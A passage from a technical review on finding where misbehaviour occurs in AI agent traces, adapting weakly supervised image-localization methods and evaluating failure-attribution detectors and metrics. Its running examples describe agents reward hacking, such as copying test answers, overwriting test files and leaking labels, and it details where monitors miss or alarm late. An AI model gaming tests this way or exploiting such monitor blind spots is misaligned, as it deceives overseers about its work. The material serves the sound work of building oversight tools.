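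Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them with direct prompts in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The table compares some of their results with those of Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues. The two teams divided Who&When differently. A single run changes the score by 1.6 points in the short set and by over 3 points in the long one.

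| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the longest step | 19.05% | 19.54% |
| ErrorProbe with GPT-5 | 49.21% | 16.09% |
| SOAP with a 9-billion-parameter model | 47.62% | 34.48% |
| Probe trained on step labels, 7-billion-parameter model | 47.62% | 28.57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.38% | 35.71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.03% | 39.29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.79% | 35.71% |

The ErrorProbe system calls a language model several times, first to look for suspicious steps and then to choose among them. Picking the longest step did better than ErrorProbe on the long runs, and better than GPT-4o's 2025 scores on both sets.

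SOAP does about as well as the large models in this table, given how few runs the tests contain. Its main advantage is that it needs only a small open model and takes less than a second per run. It can also rank every step, which helps a reviewer even if the top choice is wrong. On the long runs, which average 52 steps, the decisive error was among its five highest-scoring steps 51 percent of the time.

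The probe in the fourth row helps show how much step labels add. Zheng and colleagues trained it on the activations at the last token of each step, with the decisive error as the positive example and every other step as a negative. The same 7-billion-parameter model got at most 14.29 percent on the short runs when they asked it directly. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap", because the model's activations contain information that its answers don't express.

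That interpretation goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The probe learned from step labels, while the prompted model had none, so the probe could learn patterns specific to the dataset. In the short runs, for example, the decisive error comes on average at the fourth of about nine steps. A probe might use this if the activations reflect a step's position.

A second experiment gives more direct support. Zheng and colleagues found *attention heads*, parts of the model's attention mechanism, that often focused on the faulty step. They picked a step by a vote among these heads, then changed the activations of other heads to make the model more likely to name that step. This *grafting* beat the best direct prompt in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. They still needed step labels to choose the voting heads, but the information that improved the model's answers came from its own attention.

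Neither experiment shows that coarse labels are as good as fine ones. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also trained a probe on the step labels they had used for tuning, and it scored 43.9 percent on the short runs and 20.7 percent on the long ones. SOAP did better on both, but the probe had labels from only about 25 short runs and a dozen long ones. A fair comparison would vary the number of labeled runs to find how many the probe needs to outperform SOAP.

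A different approach gets step scores from the coarse rewards that developers already use to train agents. In reinforcement learning, the reward often depends only on how the whole run ended. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare the probability of each token after this training with its probability in the earlier model:

A = β ln(p_after/p_before)

If training lowered the probability of a command from 0.08 to 0.02, then the command's score A is β ln(0.02/0.08) = −1.39β. The step with the lowest score is the suspected error. Oh and colleagues prove that if training found the best possible solution to its objective, A equals the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the average action at the same point.

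This could help with downstream contamination, where every step after a wrong click happens in a bad situation, because a sensible attempt to recover can still have a high advantage. On the long Who&When runs, the method did nearly as well as AgenTracer, a detector other researchers had trained specifically to find these errors. But real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, and Oh and colleagues had to use whatever earlier version of each model its developer had published.

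### Peaks before and after the misbehavior

Even a detector with fine labels can give its first alarm at the wrong time. Alfano and colleagues compared the Iris Cyber Probe's first alarm with the first harmful chunk in 2,828 harmful traces. The alarm came within that chunk in 56 percent of the traces, earlier in 10 percent and later in 28 percent. The probe gave no alarm in the other 6 percent.

The late alarms suggest that the beginning of an attack is especially hard to recognize. The probe missed about 7 percent of all harmful chunks, or roughly 1,700. Over half of the missed chunks were the first harmful chunk in their trace, although first harmful chunks made up only about a ninth of all harmful chunks. One likely reason is that the first request often looks routine until later ones reveal its purpose. An alarm on the second harmful chunk is still useful to a reviewer, but it may come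 too late to stop the first harmful action.

Failed tasks can move the peak much further. In one of the long runs, a team had to compare the prices of three delivery companies. At step 8, an agent ignored an instruction to look up DHL and opened an empty FedEx form instead. The team then recorded the FedEx information as complete. SOAP's base score was 2.59 at step 8 and 2.65 at step 73, where the run ended with another search, so a difference of about 2 percent moved the peak by 65 steps. The correction raised the score at step 8 to 2.74, making it the highest again.

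Reward hacking may tend to move the peak the other way because the agent acts on purpose. An accidental error usually gives no warning, but error messages and failed retries follow it. Warning signs can precede a deliberate hack, such as an inspection of the verifier or a written plan, and afterward the tests pass and the run looks successful. This explanation fits the results for failed tasks and for *Terminal Wrench*, but confirming the reward-hacking half requires traces with labeled steps. The suspicious jump to 99 percent in the label-leakage trace is one exception.

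If the explanation is right, a correction that helps with failed tasks could make a map of reward hacking worse. Suppose a detector correctly gives its highest score, 0.8, to copying the test answers in step 5. It gives 0.5 to opening the file in step 4 and 0.2 to repeating the copied reviews in step 6. The correction multiplies each step's original score by γ = 0.6 and adds the result to the score of the step before it. Step 5 rises to 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.92, but step 4 rises to 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.98, so the highest score moves from copying the answers to opening the file.

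## Correcting a map that is too small, too wide or in the wrong place

Passing scores back to earlier steps can improve a map of a failed task but worsen a map of reward hacking, so a developer needs to know how a map is wrong before correcting it. Segmentation researchers have worked mostly on maps that are too small. Their best-known remedy is to hide the regions the map already marks and see what else the classifier can use.

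### Erasing the strongest region

In *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*, Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017) train a classifier on image labels and use its class activation maps to find the region of each object that contributes most to the classification. They paint over that region with the average color of the training images, then train the classifier again with the same labels. If the first classifier relied on dogs' heads, the next one has to recognize dogs by their bodies. After a few rounds, they merge the erased regions into one mask.

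Erasing works because training strongly corrects the cells only while the class score is low. Erasing the head lowers the score, so training then strongly corrects the cells on the body.

This is also why erasing overshoots. Once the whole dog has been erased, the image is still labeled "dog" and the push is still strong, but the remaining cells show only grass or a sofa. The classifier can lower its loss only by treating those cells as evidence of a dog. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2018) warn in *Self-Erasing Network for Integral Object Attention* that once a train has been erased, the network may classify the rails as the train.

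Wei and colleagues measured the overshoot by training segmentation networks on the regions from one to four rounds. The table shows the networks' IoU on VOC's validation images.

| Rounds | Classifier's final loss | All classes | Car | Sheep | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 44.9 | 29.2 | 61.4 | 61.3 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 49.5 | 44.2 | 69.7 | 59.3 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 54.5 | 64.5 | 58.5 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 48.8 | 59.0 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

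They stop when the classifier can no longer learn the labels well from what remains. But the loss rises in every round, and the losses alone don't establish that 0.10 is acceptable and 0.15 is too high. The researchers kept three rounds, which was also the best choice when checked against the pixel masks. No single number of rounds suits every class, because buses got worse from the second round on and cars were still improving in the fourth.

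Hou and colleagues try to limit the overshoot by marking some background in advance. They erase cells above 70 percent of the map's peak, treat cells below 5 percent as background, and look for more of the object only in between. They also train part of the network to find no object in the background cells. In the nine-cell image, the animal's body was at 17 percent of the peak, so the method would still search there. If the body had been at 4 percent, the method would have trained the network to treat it as background. The gain was small, from 56.1 with ordinary erasing to 57.3.

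### Capping the strongest responses

Kim, Han and Kim (2021), in *Discriminative Region Suppression for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, weaken the strongest responses instead of removing them. For each pattern the network detects, they find its highest value in the image and lower any value above a fixed fraction of that maximum.

Suppose a pattern has a value of 10 on a cat's head, 5 on its body and 1 on the sofa. A cap at 55 percent of the peak changes these to 5.5, 5 and 1, so the body's value is now 91 percent of the peak instead of 50. A cap at 10 percent would set all three to 1 and make the cat indistinguishable from the sofa. The cap also applies during training, where it limits how much the head alone can raise the class score.

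The final segmentation network scored 50.1 without a cap, 51.9 with a cap at 90 percent, 62.8 at 55 percent and 59.6 at 40 percent. A version that learned its own caps scored 62.9 and classified images more accurately than the one with a cap at 55 percent (72.6 against 68.7 percent). Strong suppression can therefore improve the map while making detection less accurate.

The gain of almost 13 points is about twice what Wei and colleagues got from erasing, but the two teams started from different networks. Both teams used a salient-object detector to identify background, which must have prevented some of the spill. Developers have no equivalent tool for agent traces, so the same remedies could overshoot more on traces than on images.

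Another option is to hide random parts of the image. *FickleNet* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2019) makes 200 maps of each image, each time ignoring a different random 90 percent of the positions around each cell. It marks a pixel if the pixel's score passes a threshold in any of the maps. This raised the segmentation score by 2.2 points, to 61.2, over the method it builds on. But accepting a pixel because of a single map also lets in rare mistakes. If a background pixel had a 1 percent chance of passing the threshold in each map, and the maps were independent, it would have an 87 percent chance of being marked.

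### Hiding without retraining

Adversarial erasing overshoots because it keeps training on an image after the object has been erased. Sun and colleagues avoid this by hiding regions only when they read the map. In each pass they hide everything above 70 percent of the map's peak value, and they stop when the newly marked area is less than 1 percent of the image.

This can work because the classifier already responds, at least weakly, to most of the object. Combining the hiding with separate maps for four parts of each image raised the gain from 2.2 to 4.2 points. The combination took 40 minutes for 1,464 images, compared with 13 minutes for plain maps and six hours for retraining the classifier.

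Because the classifier's weights stay fixed, it cannot learn to treat the grass as evidence of a dog during the procedure. But the procedure can still add context that the classifier has already learned to mark. For example, if the classifier gives water a high score for "boat", hiding the boat leaves the water as the next region to add.

### Hide and rescore in text

The same procedure can be applied to an answer that contains false statements. Suppose a detector uses attention pooling, so the answer's score is an average of sentence values weighted by attention. It gives these values and weights to a short biography:

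| Sentence | Value | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist. | −3 | 1% |
| 2. She was born in Vienna in 1867. | 4 | 3% |
| 3. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. | −3 | 1% |
| 4. She discovered uranium. | 4 | 14% |
| 5. She won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Literature. | 5 | 80% |
| 6. She died in 1934. | −3 | 1% |

Sentences 2, 4 and 5 are false. A map of attention times value gives them 0.12, 0.56 and 4.00, so a threshold at 20 percent of the peak marks only sentence 5. The developer then hides sentence 5, which has the largest contribution, rescales the remaining attention to 100 percent, and recomputes the score.

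| Hidden sentences | Answer's score | Largest remaining contribution |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.59 | sentence 5 (4.00) |
| 5 | 2.95 | sentence 4 (2.80) |
| 4, 5 | 0.50 | sentence 2 (2.00) |
| 2, 4, 5 | −3.00 | none above zero |

To decide when to stop, the developer scores a set of clean answers. If 95 percent of them score below −1, the procedure ends when the biography's score falls below −1, by which point it has found exactly the three false sentences. A less strict rule that stopped as soon as the detector was less than 85 percent sure that the answer was false (a score below 1.73) would miss one of them, sentence 2.

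The clean answers should have gaps too, because a text with missing sentences can get an unusual score for that reason alone. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), which tests how models reuse their earlier reasoning, compares deleting the sentences that seem to carry the evidence with deleting other sentences of about the same total length. The same control is useful for a detector. If both deletions lower its score equally, it was probably not responding to the sentences that seemed to carry the evidence.

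In this example, the developer could have found the false sentences by reading the values directly. Hiding sentences adds little when a probe takes the highest score from a left-to-right model. Removing sentence 5 can't change the activations for sentences 1 to 4, so the procedure follows the original ranking among those sentences. Hiding should be more useful with attention pooling, models that read in both directions, and detectors that give only an overall score.

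The closest precedent for text is *What made you do this?* by Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), who look for the smallest set of words that is enough for a classifier to reach its decision. They repeatedly mask the word that matters least until every word is masked, then restore words in reverse order until the score crosses the decision threshold again. They mask the resulting set and look for another in the remaining text, stopping when that text no longer supports the decision. In one beer review, they found three separate sets of words that each led the classifier to predict a good aroma.

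This search handles two cases that simpler methods can't. If an agent copies the test answers in two lines and either line alone triggers the detector, the search finds one line, masks it and then finds the other. If an agent books a hot tub for a pregnant client, the search should return the two conflicting facts as a single set. But finding the first set alone takes about 35,000 detector runs for a trace of 264 commands, though many can run in parallel. Masking everything the search finds is guaranteed to change the detector's decision, but the marked text may not have been at fault.

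Two papers use parts of the procedure for other purposes. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces planted text in documents that a language model has retrieved. It hides one chunk at a time and reruns the model, then does the same with the sentences and phrases inside the most suspicious chunks. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026), which detects machine-written text, instead drops the least suspicious passages, those that look most human, and classifies the rest. It can also score several sentences together because scores for single sentences can be unstable, a precaution that would also suit misbehavior detectors.

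No published study seems to have tested the full procedure on misbehavior yet, which would mean training a detector on coarse labels, hiding the sentences it scores highest, rescoring the text, and checking the final map against human marks. The image results are a reason to try it, but we can't tell from them how large the gain would be.

### Growing a mark into its neighbors

Another way to enlarge a map is to start from a confident mark and extend it to neighboring units. Rathi and Radford extended their medical labels to adjacent tokens with slight medical activation, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified.

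In "insert the catheter", suppose only "catheter" is a seed and the other two words have slight medical activation. The first pass adds "the", and the second adds "insert", which now has a marked neighbor. If "the" had no medical activation, both "the" and "insert" would stay unmarked.

A mark spreads further when slight activation is more common. If each token is slightly active with probability q, independently of the others, the mark grows by an average of q/(1 − q) tokens on each side, which is one token when q is 0.5 and nine when q is 0.9. Rathi and Radford chose their thresholds mostly by inspecting the results, which is easier with medical terms than with long agent traces.

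A language model can also determine where a mark should end. *Ask a Local* (2025) selects words whose score for being false is well above the answer's average, then prompts a model to extend each one to a complete name or clause. The model provides some of the boundary information that SAM provides for images. However, comparing words with the answer's average works best when few words are false. If false words score 1 and the rest score 0, the false words are three standard deviations above the average when they make up a tenth of the answer, but only one when they make up half.

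HaMI's smoothness penalty builds a similar assumption into training. Niu and colleagues did not report a comparison of HaMI with and without the penalty, so we don't know whether it improves the map.

Both methods assume that misbehavior comes in unbroken stretches, which is reasonable for a false name but often a poor assumption for an agent's actions. Three bad steps in a row, each scoring 1 among steps that score 0, have a smoothness penalty of 2. If the same three steps are far apart, the penalty is 6, so training discourages a correct map of scattered misbehavior.

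Growing has the same problem. Suppose an agent copies the test answers at step 5, does honest work for 35 steps, and trains on the copied data at step 41. A mark that spreads from step 5 either stops immediately and misses step 41, or covers the 35 honest steps in between, for a precision of 2/37, or about 0.05. A better rule would connect step 5 to step 41 because step 41 reads the file that step 5 changed.

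Growing also depends on where the seeds are. Lee, Kim and colleagues note that seeds are difficult to extend to the rest of an object if they all lie on its most distinctive part.

### Clean examples with the same context

Correcting a map that is too wide usually requires different training data, such as *hard negatives*. These are clean examples that a detector tends to mistake for bad ones, like the pictures of rails without a train. For reward hacking, they are traces in which an agent inspects the tests and then does the task honestly.

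Suppose a developer has equal numbers of hacked and clean traces. Agents inspect the tests in 90 percent of the hacked traces and 5 percent of the clean ones, and they overwrite a test file in 60 and 2 percent. The best predictions from each action alone are

inspecting the tests: 90/(90 + 5) = 0.95

overwriting a test file: 60/(60 + 2) = 0.97

A threshold of 0.9 marks both the inspection and the overwriting. If the developer chooses clean traces so that 60 percent of them include an inspection, the figure for the inspection falls to 90/150 = 0.60 and the figure for the overwriting stays the same, so the threshold marks only the overwriting.

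Ordinary clean examples don't have this effect. Lee, Oh and colleagues point out that a picture of a fish in an aquarium doesn't help a classifier learn about trains. They suggest looking among the images that dataset builders discard. An earlier version of VOC includes only 9,963 of the 44,269 candidate images collected for it, and most of the rest probably showed background. Agent developers have a similar supply in the honest runs from everyday use. They could run their current detector on these runs and keep those it wrongly flags.

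Someone still has to check that the selected traces are clean. If a share r of them contains real misbehavior, finding n hard negatives takes n/(1 − r) checks on average. That is 1.25 checks per usable example at r = 0.2 and two at r = 0.5. Missed hacks are probably more common in traces labeled clean than missed trains are in pictures, and a trace takes longer to check than a picture. Skipping the check would be worse, though, because any hack left among the negatives trains the detector not to flag it.

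Lee, Oh and colleagues also combined hard negatives with methods that widen a map. AdvCAM, which alters the image to bring out more of the object, scored 55.5 on its own. Adding hard negatives raised the score to 59.1, mainly by improving precision from 66.8 to 71.5 percent. Hard negatives added only 1.1 points to the score of SEAM, another widening method.

For text, it makes sense to remove the spill first. In the label-leakage trace, a detector that has learned to mark the 99 percent in step 8 will still give a high score after the developer hides steps 4 to 7. Under the stopping rule, the developer would then continue and add step 8 to the map.

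Simply adding negative images had little effect, possibly because the network could distinguish empty rails from rails under a train. A probe on a left-to-right model has less opportunity to make this kind of distinction in the context before a hack. When an agent opens the tests, the activations can reflect an existing plan to cheat but not a hack that comes later. Negative examples should therefore work better for harmless preparation than for the consequences of a hack, where the activations can reflect the whole hack.

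HaMI gets some of the same benefit without new data by lowering the scores of the most suspicious tokens in each correct answer. But it can only correct false alarms that occur on the existing clean answers. If no honest agent in the training data inspects the tests, HaMI has no clean example on which to lower the score of an inspection.

When such examples don't exist, image researchers can make them. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) trains a network to separate objects from backgrounds, fill in the holes left in the backgrounds, and recombine the objects and backgrounds. The method needed location labels for only a few hundred images and improved classification even when every training image had the misleading background. *Weakly Supervised Object Segmentation by Background Conditional Divergence* (2025) uses sonar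 images with no object in them, both as negatives and as new backgrounds for the segmented objects.

Traces are harder to recombine because each result depends on the commands before it. A developer who replaces the copying in step 5 with honest work can't keep the 99 percent result in step 8. The agent has to continue from the changed step. The new trace is a realistic counterexample that keeps the preparation without the copying, but it usually lacks the suspicious result.

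Some researchers try to reduce spill without extra labels or examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization* (2025) deals with detectors of industrial smoke, which tend to confuse smoke with chimneys. It encourages different kinds of network to produce consistent results, which may remove mistakes that only one network makes. But if chimneys predict the label "smoke", all the networks can learn to mark chimneys as smoke.

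### What dependencies can fix

When a map peaks on the wrong step, knowing which steps depend on which can help find the right one. SOAP estimates these dependencies from a language model's attention. A developer can often identify them more reliably from the log by tracking which files each command reads and writes.

Suppose the map of the label-leakage trace marks only step 8. In that step, the agent tested the model it had trained in step 7 on the data from steps 5 and 6. The copied answers came from the file in step 4, which the agent had found in step 1. Replacing the mark on step 8 with marks on these earlier steps raises the IoU from 0 to 4/5 = 0.80. The new map correctly leaves out steps 2 and 3, because the first model played no part in the result.

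However, the log does not show that step 1 was harmless. Listing the files isn't misconduct just because every later step may depend on it. The links also become less useful if they include everything that influenced the agent's decisions. The agent saw its score of 81 percent before it opened the answers, and may have opened them because of that score. A language model can use all the earlier text when it chooses a command, so by this standard every earlier step is a possible cause.

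The developer also can't tell from the links whether to search backward or forward from the peak. That depends on whether the detector tends to mark consequences or preparation, which the developer can learn only from a sample of traces with labeled steps.

Some failures happen because the agent skipped a step, so the log has no entry to mark as the cause. If the agent never checked a result, for example, the map can mark the point where the check should have happened, but someone has to decide where that was.

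Rerunning the agent can settle some of the remaining questions. If the agent continues from step 5 without copying the answers and its score stays near 81 percent, the copying probably caused the jump. If listing the files with a different command in step 1 changes nothing, the developer can remove that step from the map.

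## Testing a map, setting its threshold and deciding when to buy finer labels

Even a perfect detection score can't show whether a map marks the right steps. Suppose a test set has 100 hacked traces like the label-leakage run and 100 clean ones. In every hacked trace, the agent copies the test answers in step 5 and the scoring program prints 99 percent in step 8. No clean run prints more than 85 percent. A simple detector scores each step by the accuracy printed there, or 0 if none is printed, and gives the trace its highest step score.

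Every hacked trace then scores 0.99 and no clean trace scores above 0.85, so the AUROC is 1. The misbehavior is at steps 4 to 7, but the map peaks at step 8 in all 100 hacked traces.

Mean and maximum pooling ignore the order of the steps, so this can happen with any detector that uses them. Shuffling the step scores within each trace would not change any trace's score, so the detection results would stay the same.

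Stopping training when detection is best can also leave a developer with one of the worse maps. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, trained image classifiers on photographs of birds. Localization typically peaked early and then got worse, while classification peaked later.

### Measures for different uses

| Measure | What it counts | Main use |
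|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall over tokens | Filtering text |
| IoU | Units marked in both map and truth, divided by units marked in either | Comparing the extent of a map with the truth |
| Chunk recall at a fixed false-alarm rate | Share of bad chunks flagged when, say, 5% of clean traces raise an alarm | Live monitoring |
| Exact-step accuracy | Share of traces where the top-scoring step is the annotated one | Debugging |
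| Accuracy within a tolerance | Share of traces where the top-scoring step is within k steps of the annotated one | Review |
| Delay of the first alert | Steps or tokens between the start of the misbehavior and the first alarm | Stopping a run |

For a single trace, F1 and IoU always rank maps in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU). The map that marked steps 1 to 9 had an IoU of 0.44, so its F1 is 0.62. How a developer averages over traces matters more. Suppose one trace has 1,000 bad tokens, nine others have 10 each, and the map finds only the 1,000. Recall over all bad tokens is 1,000/1,090, or 92 percent, but the average recall per trace is 10 percent. Recall over all bad tokens suits someone filtering text, while the per-trace average suits a reviewer who has to understand every trace.

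Chunk recall should be reported with the share of all harmless chunks flagged. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by the share of clean traces flagged, because one false alarm can interrupt a harmless session. When they lowered the target from 5 to 1 percent of clean traces, the Iris probe's recall on harmful chunks fell from 93.1 to 65.0 percent. At the 5 percent setting, a probe with a different architecture had higher recall, 95.5 percent, and flagged about as many clean traces, but it flagged 16.0 percent of all harmless chunks, compared with 10.8 percent for Iris. A false-alarm rate based on clean traces can hide over-localization because it doesn't count harmless chunks flagged inside harmful traces.

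Exact-step accuracy is strict, and easier measures can make a detector look much better. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues gave GPT-4o the long Who&When runs, it named the responsible agent in 59.8 percent of them and the decisive step in 6.9 percent.

A tolerance gives credit for near misses, but it also raises the score of random guesses. In a run of 156 steps, a random guess has about a 7 percent chance (11/156) of landing within five steps of an error near the middle. In a ten-step run with the error at step 5, every guess is within five steps.

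Error can instead be measured as the distance to an interval of acceptable answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) does this for the training step at which a model begins to hack its reward. In one training run, the most likely onset was step 301, but any step from 301 to 443 was plausible. One detector's estimate, step 383, was 82 steps from the most likely onset but inside the interval. Over six training runs, that detector's total error was 120 steps when measured from the most likely onsets and 11 when measured from the intervals. Another detector's total fell only from 274 to 224, mainly because it missed one interval by 180 steps.

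These intervals came from varying the thresholds in the definition of onset. For agent traces, the interval could run from the earliest to the latest step annotators chose. Most of the remaining error would then come from the detector rather than from disagreement among annotators.

Average delay can look good because it leaves out traces where the monitor raised no alarm. Two of the simpler monitors that Wang and colleagues tested raised no alarm in three of the six runs, so their total errors cover only the other three. A developer should report the share of traces without an alarm separately. They should also report early and late alarms separately, since an alarm ten steps early and another ten steps late have an average delay of zero.

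### Baselines that ignore what the steps say

An exact-step accuracy of 20 percent could be impressive for long traces but worthless for short ones, so it helps to compare detectors with simple baselines. The table shows the accuracies that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues measured for two such baselines and two trained detectors, OAT and StepFinder. OAT learns what successful runs look like, and StepFinder learns from failed runs with step labels.

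| Dataset | Random step | Longest step | OAT | StepFinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | 12.1% | 19.1% | 16.7% | 15.9% |
| Who&When, long runs | 5.1% | 19.5% | 10.1% | 13.3% |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | 8.6% | 10.1% | 15.4% | 18.3% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 5.2% | 11.6% | 18.8% | 6.7% |

Choosing the longest step beat both trained detectors on both parts of Who&When. This comparison may understate the detectors' ability, since both had trained on other data and StepFinder used a different language model from its original one. On the long runs, the detectors were two to three times as accurate as a random guess, which would look like a clear success without the longest-step baseline.

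Always guessing the same position can be an even stronger baseline. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on failed runs with step labels, mostly from a dataset of 6,257 runs with planted errors. The detector found the right step in 90.9 percent of runs when its training data included runs from the same agent frameworks. When each framework was held out in turn, accuracy fell to 49.0 percent, slightly below the 49.4 percent scored by always choosing the last step.

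The last-step rule got much of that score from a few frameworks with many runs. When every framework was weighted equally, the detector scored 55.0 percent and the rule 29.1 percent. On the short Who&When runs, where the failures are natural, the last step was correct less than 1 percent of the time. A developer should therefore try the first, middle and last steps and use the best of them as the baseline.

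### How image researchers used location labels without counting them

Between 2016 and 2019, several methods seemed to improve greatly on class activation maps while still using only image labels. The share of images with both the right class and a good box rose from 49.4 to 62.3 percent on a dataset of 200 bird species, and from 43.6 to 48.7 percent on ImageNet.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found that much of this progress was not real. The methods had settings such as the threshold or how much of an image to erase. Some researchers had chosen these by checking scores on the test images, which have boxes, and another team had picked its threshold by looking at a few maps. Both approaches use information about location that nobody counted as supervision.

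To make the comparison fair, Choe and colleagues tuned the plain class activation map (CAM) and five later methods on the same location-labeled images, five or ten per class, trying 30 random combinations of settings for each method. They also trained an ordinary network directly on those labeled images, and scored a baseline that always predicts a blob in the center of the image.

| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Average |
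|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob in the center | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Best later method (Hide-and-Seek) | 63.4 | 70.7 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| Network trained on the location labels | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |

The first two columns give the share of images whose predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.5. The third gives average precision over pixels, which combines all thresholds. On average, the best later method beat CAM by 0.2 points, while training on the location labels beat it by 11.9.

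Part of the earlier apparent progress came from using a fixed threshold. With the threshold at 20 percent of the map's peak, a method that spreads its scores more evenly than CAM gets a larger box, even if its map separates the object from the background no better. When each method used its own best threshold, the differences between methods mostly disappeared.

Three of the five later methods hide or erase parts of the image or its features, the usual remedy for maps that are too small. In these tests, stronger erasing generally made the boxes worse. Erasing did improve masks in Wei and colleagues' segmentation experiments, but it seems risky without fine labels to show when to stop. On the bird images, about two thirds of the randomly chosen settings did worse than the blob in the center. Choe and colleagues therefore recommend plain CAM, which has few settings, when no location labels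 are available.

One or two labeled images per class were enough to beat CAM on birds and OpenImages, but ImageNet needed eight to ten per class, which is at least 8,000 images in total. The bird result is unusually favorable because every image contains a bird, so a network can learn what to mark from all 200 species at once.

Murtaza and colleagues object that this protocol is still unrealistic. It requires 10,000 images with boxes to tune a method on ImageNet, and it picks the best threshold using the test boxes, which a developer wouldn't have. They instead tune on boxes produced by existing models. In their tests, tuning on these rough boxes gave about the same accuracy as tuning on human-drawn ones, while tuning on class labels and setting the threshold automatically did much worse. However, one of the existing models was trained on a large set of boxes.

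The two teams also disagree about the early peak in localization. Choe and colleagues consider it mostly noise, because localization scores fluctuate widely early in training, and recommend using the final version of a model. Murtaza and colleagues use their rough boxes to choose an earlier version. A developer can settle this for a particular detector by choosing the best version on one set of labeled traces and comparing it with the final version on another set, where its advantage should disappear if the peak was noise.

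### The labels behind SOAP

The same question applies to SOAP. It trains without step labels, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used step labels set aside for tuning to choose the language model layer, the range of directions, the attention layers and the correction strength. The range of directions alone had 210 options at each layer.

Before the correction, the chosen range found the decisive error in 39.2 percent of the short Who&When runs. The same number of directions from the top of the list scored 12.7 percent, and all 20 directions scored 12.2 percent, about the same as picking a step at random. Without step labels, a developer could easily have used either of these sets and concluded that the method doesn't work. The labels mattered much less on the long runs, where the top directions did exactly as well as the chosen range.

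Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose SOAP's settings without using the test labels, so its reported accuracy is not inflated in the way the early image results were. But SOAP's results don't show how well it would work with no step labels. Even when the researchers took the directions from one dataset and tested them on another, they chose the settings again with step labels from the second.

SOAP beat the probe trained on the tuning labels in all eight combinations of four datasets and two language models, although training on such labels had worked very well for Choe and colleagues. The gap was largest on the CaptainAgent part of TraceElephant, where, with one of the models, SOAP scored 35.7 percent and the probe 18.6 percent.

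The number of labels probably explains the difference. The tuning set for that dataset contains only 17 runs, a fifth of the total, each with one positive step, and the probe had 4,096 weights to learn. The networks that beat CAM were trained on hundreds or thousands of labeled images, each with many labeled pixels. A developer with a few dozen labeled traces should probably use them to choose settings. One with several hundred should also try training a detector on them and compare the two approaches.

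### Marking a random sample

To test a map properly, a developer needs some finely marked traces. The procedure below is a reasonable minimum.

1. Write down what counts as misbehavior and whether the unit is a token, chunk or step.
2. Draw 100 traces at random from those labeled "misbehaved". Choosing only traces that the detector flagged would hide its misses.
3. Have one person mark all 100 without seeing the map, and have a second person independently mark 30 of them.
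4. Score the second person's marks against the first person's, using the same measure as for the detector.
5. Split the 100 traces at random into two halves, and choose the threshold and any other settings on one half.
6. Score the detector and the baselines on the other half.

The experts who annotated Who&When needed a little under half an hour per run. At that rate, the 130 markings would take about 60 hours.

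The detector's score should be judged against how often the two people agree. If the second person chooses the same step as the first in 21 of the 30 traces (70 percent), a detector that matches the first person 65 percent of the time is nearly as good as a person. On *LongRCA Bench*, where pairs of annotators agreed on 40.3 percent of steps, a detector that scored 40 percent would also be nearly as good as a person. If agreement is very low, the two people should discuss their disagreements and rewrite the definition before anyone marks more traces.

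The sample also determines how precise the result is. If a detector is right on a share p of n traces, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.5 and n = 100, the margin is 1.96 × 0.05 = 0.098, or about 10 points either way, so a measured accuracy of 50 percent is consistent with a true accuracy between about 40 and 60 percent. With 50 test traces, the margin is 14 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes nearly 400 traces.

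A developer can recover most of the lost precision by also choosing a threshold on the second half, testing it on the first, and combining the two sets of results. Exact-step accuracy needs no threshold, so all 100 traces can serve as test data if the developer hasn't used them to choose any other settings.

Choosing and testing on the same traces requires fewer traces but tends to overstate accuracy. If 20 unrelated detectors each have a true accuracy of 50 percent, the best score among them on 50 traces will average about 63 percent, purely by luck. The effect is smaller when choosing among thresholds for a single detector, because their results are more similar.

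Comparing two detectors on the same traces is more precise than comparing scores from separate samples. Suppose only detector A is right on 15 of 100 traces and only detector B is right on 5. A is ahead by 10 points, with a margin of

1.96 × √(15 + 5 − (15 − 5)²/100)/100 = 0.085

or 8.5 points, so the lead is probably real. If the scores came from two separate samples of 100, the margin would be about 14 points.

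Chunks from the same trace are not independent, so counting them separately makes a result look too precise. If 100 traces have five bad chunks each, and the correlation between detections in the same trace is 0.5, the 500 chunks give about as much information as 167 independent ones (500/(1 + 4 × 0.5)). At 50 percent recall, the margin of error is then 7.6 percentage points instead of 4.4. Alfano and colleagues account for this by resampling whole groups of related traces when they estimate uncertainty.

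### Setting the threshold for false alarms

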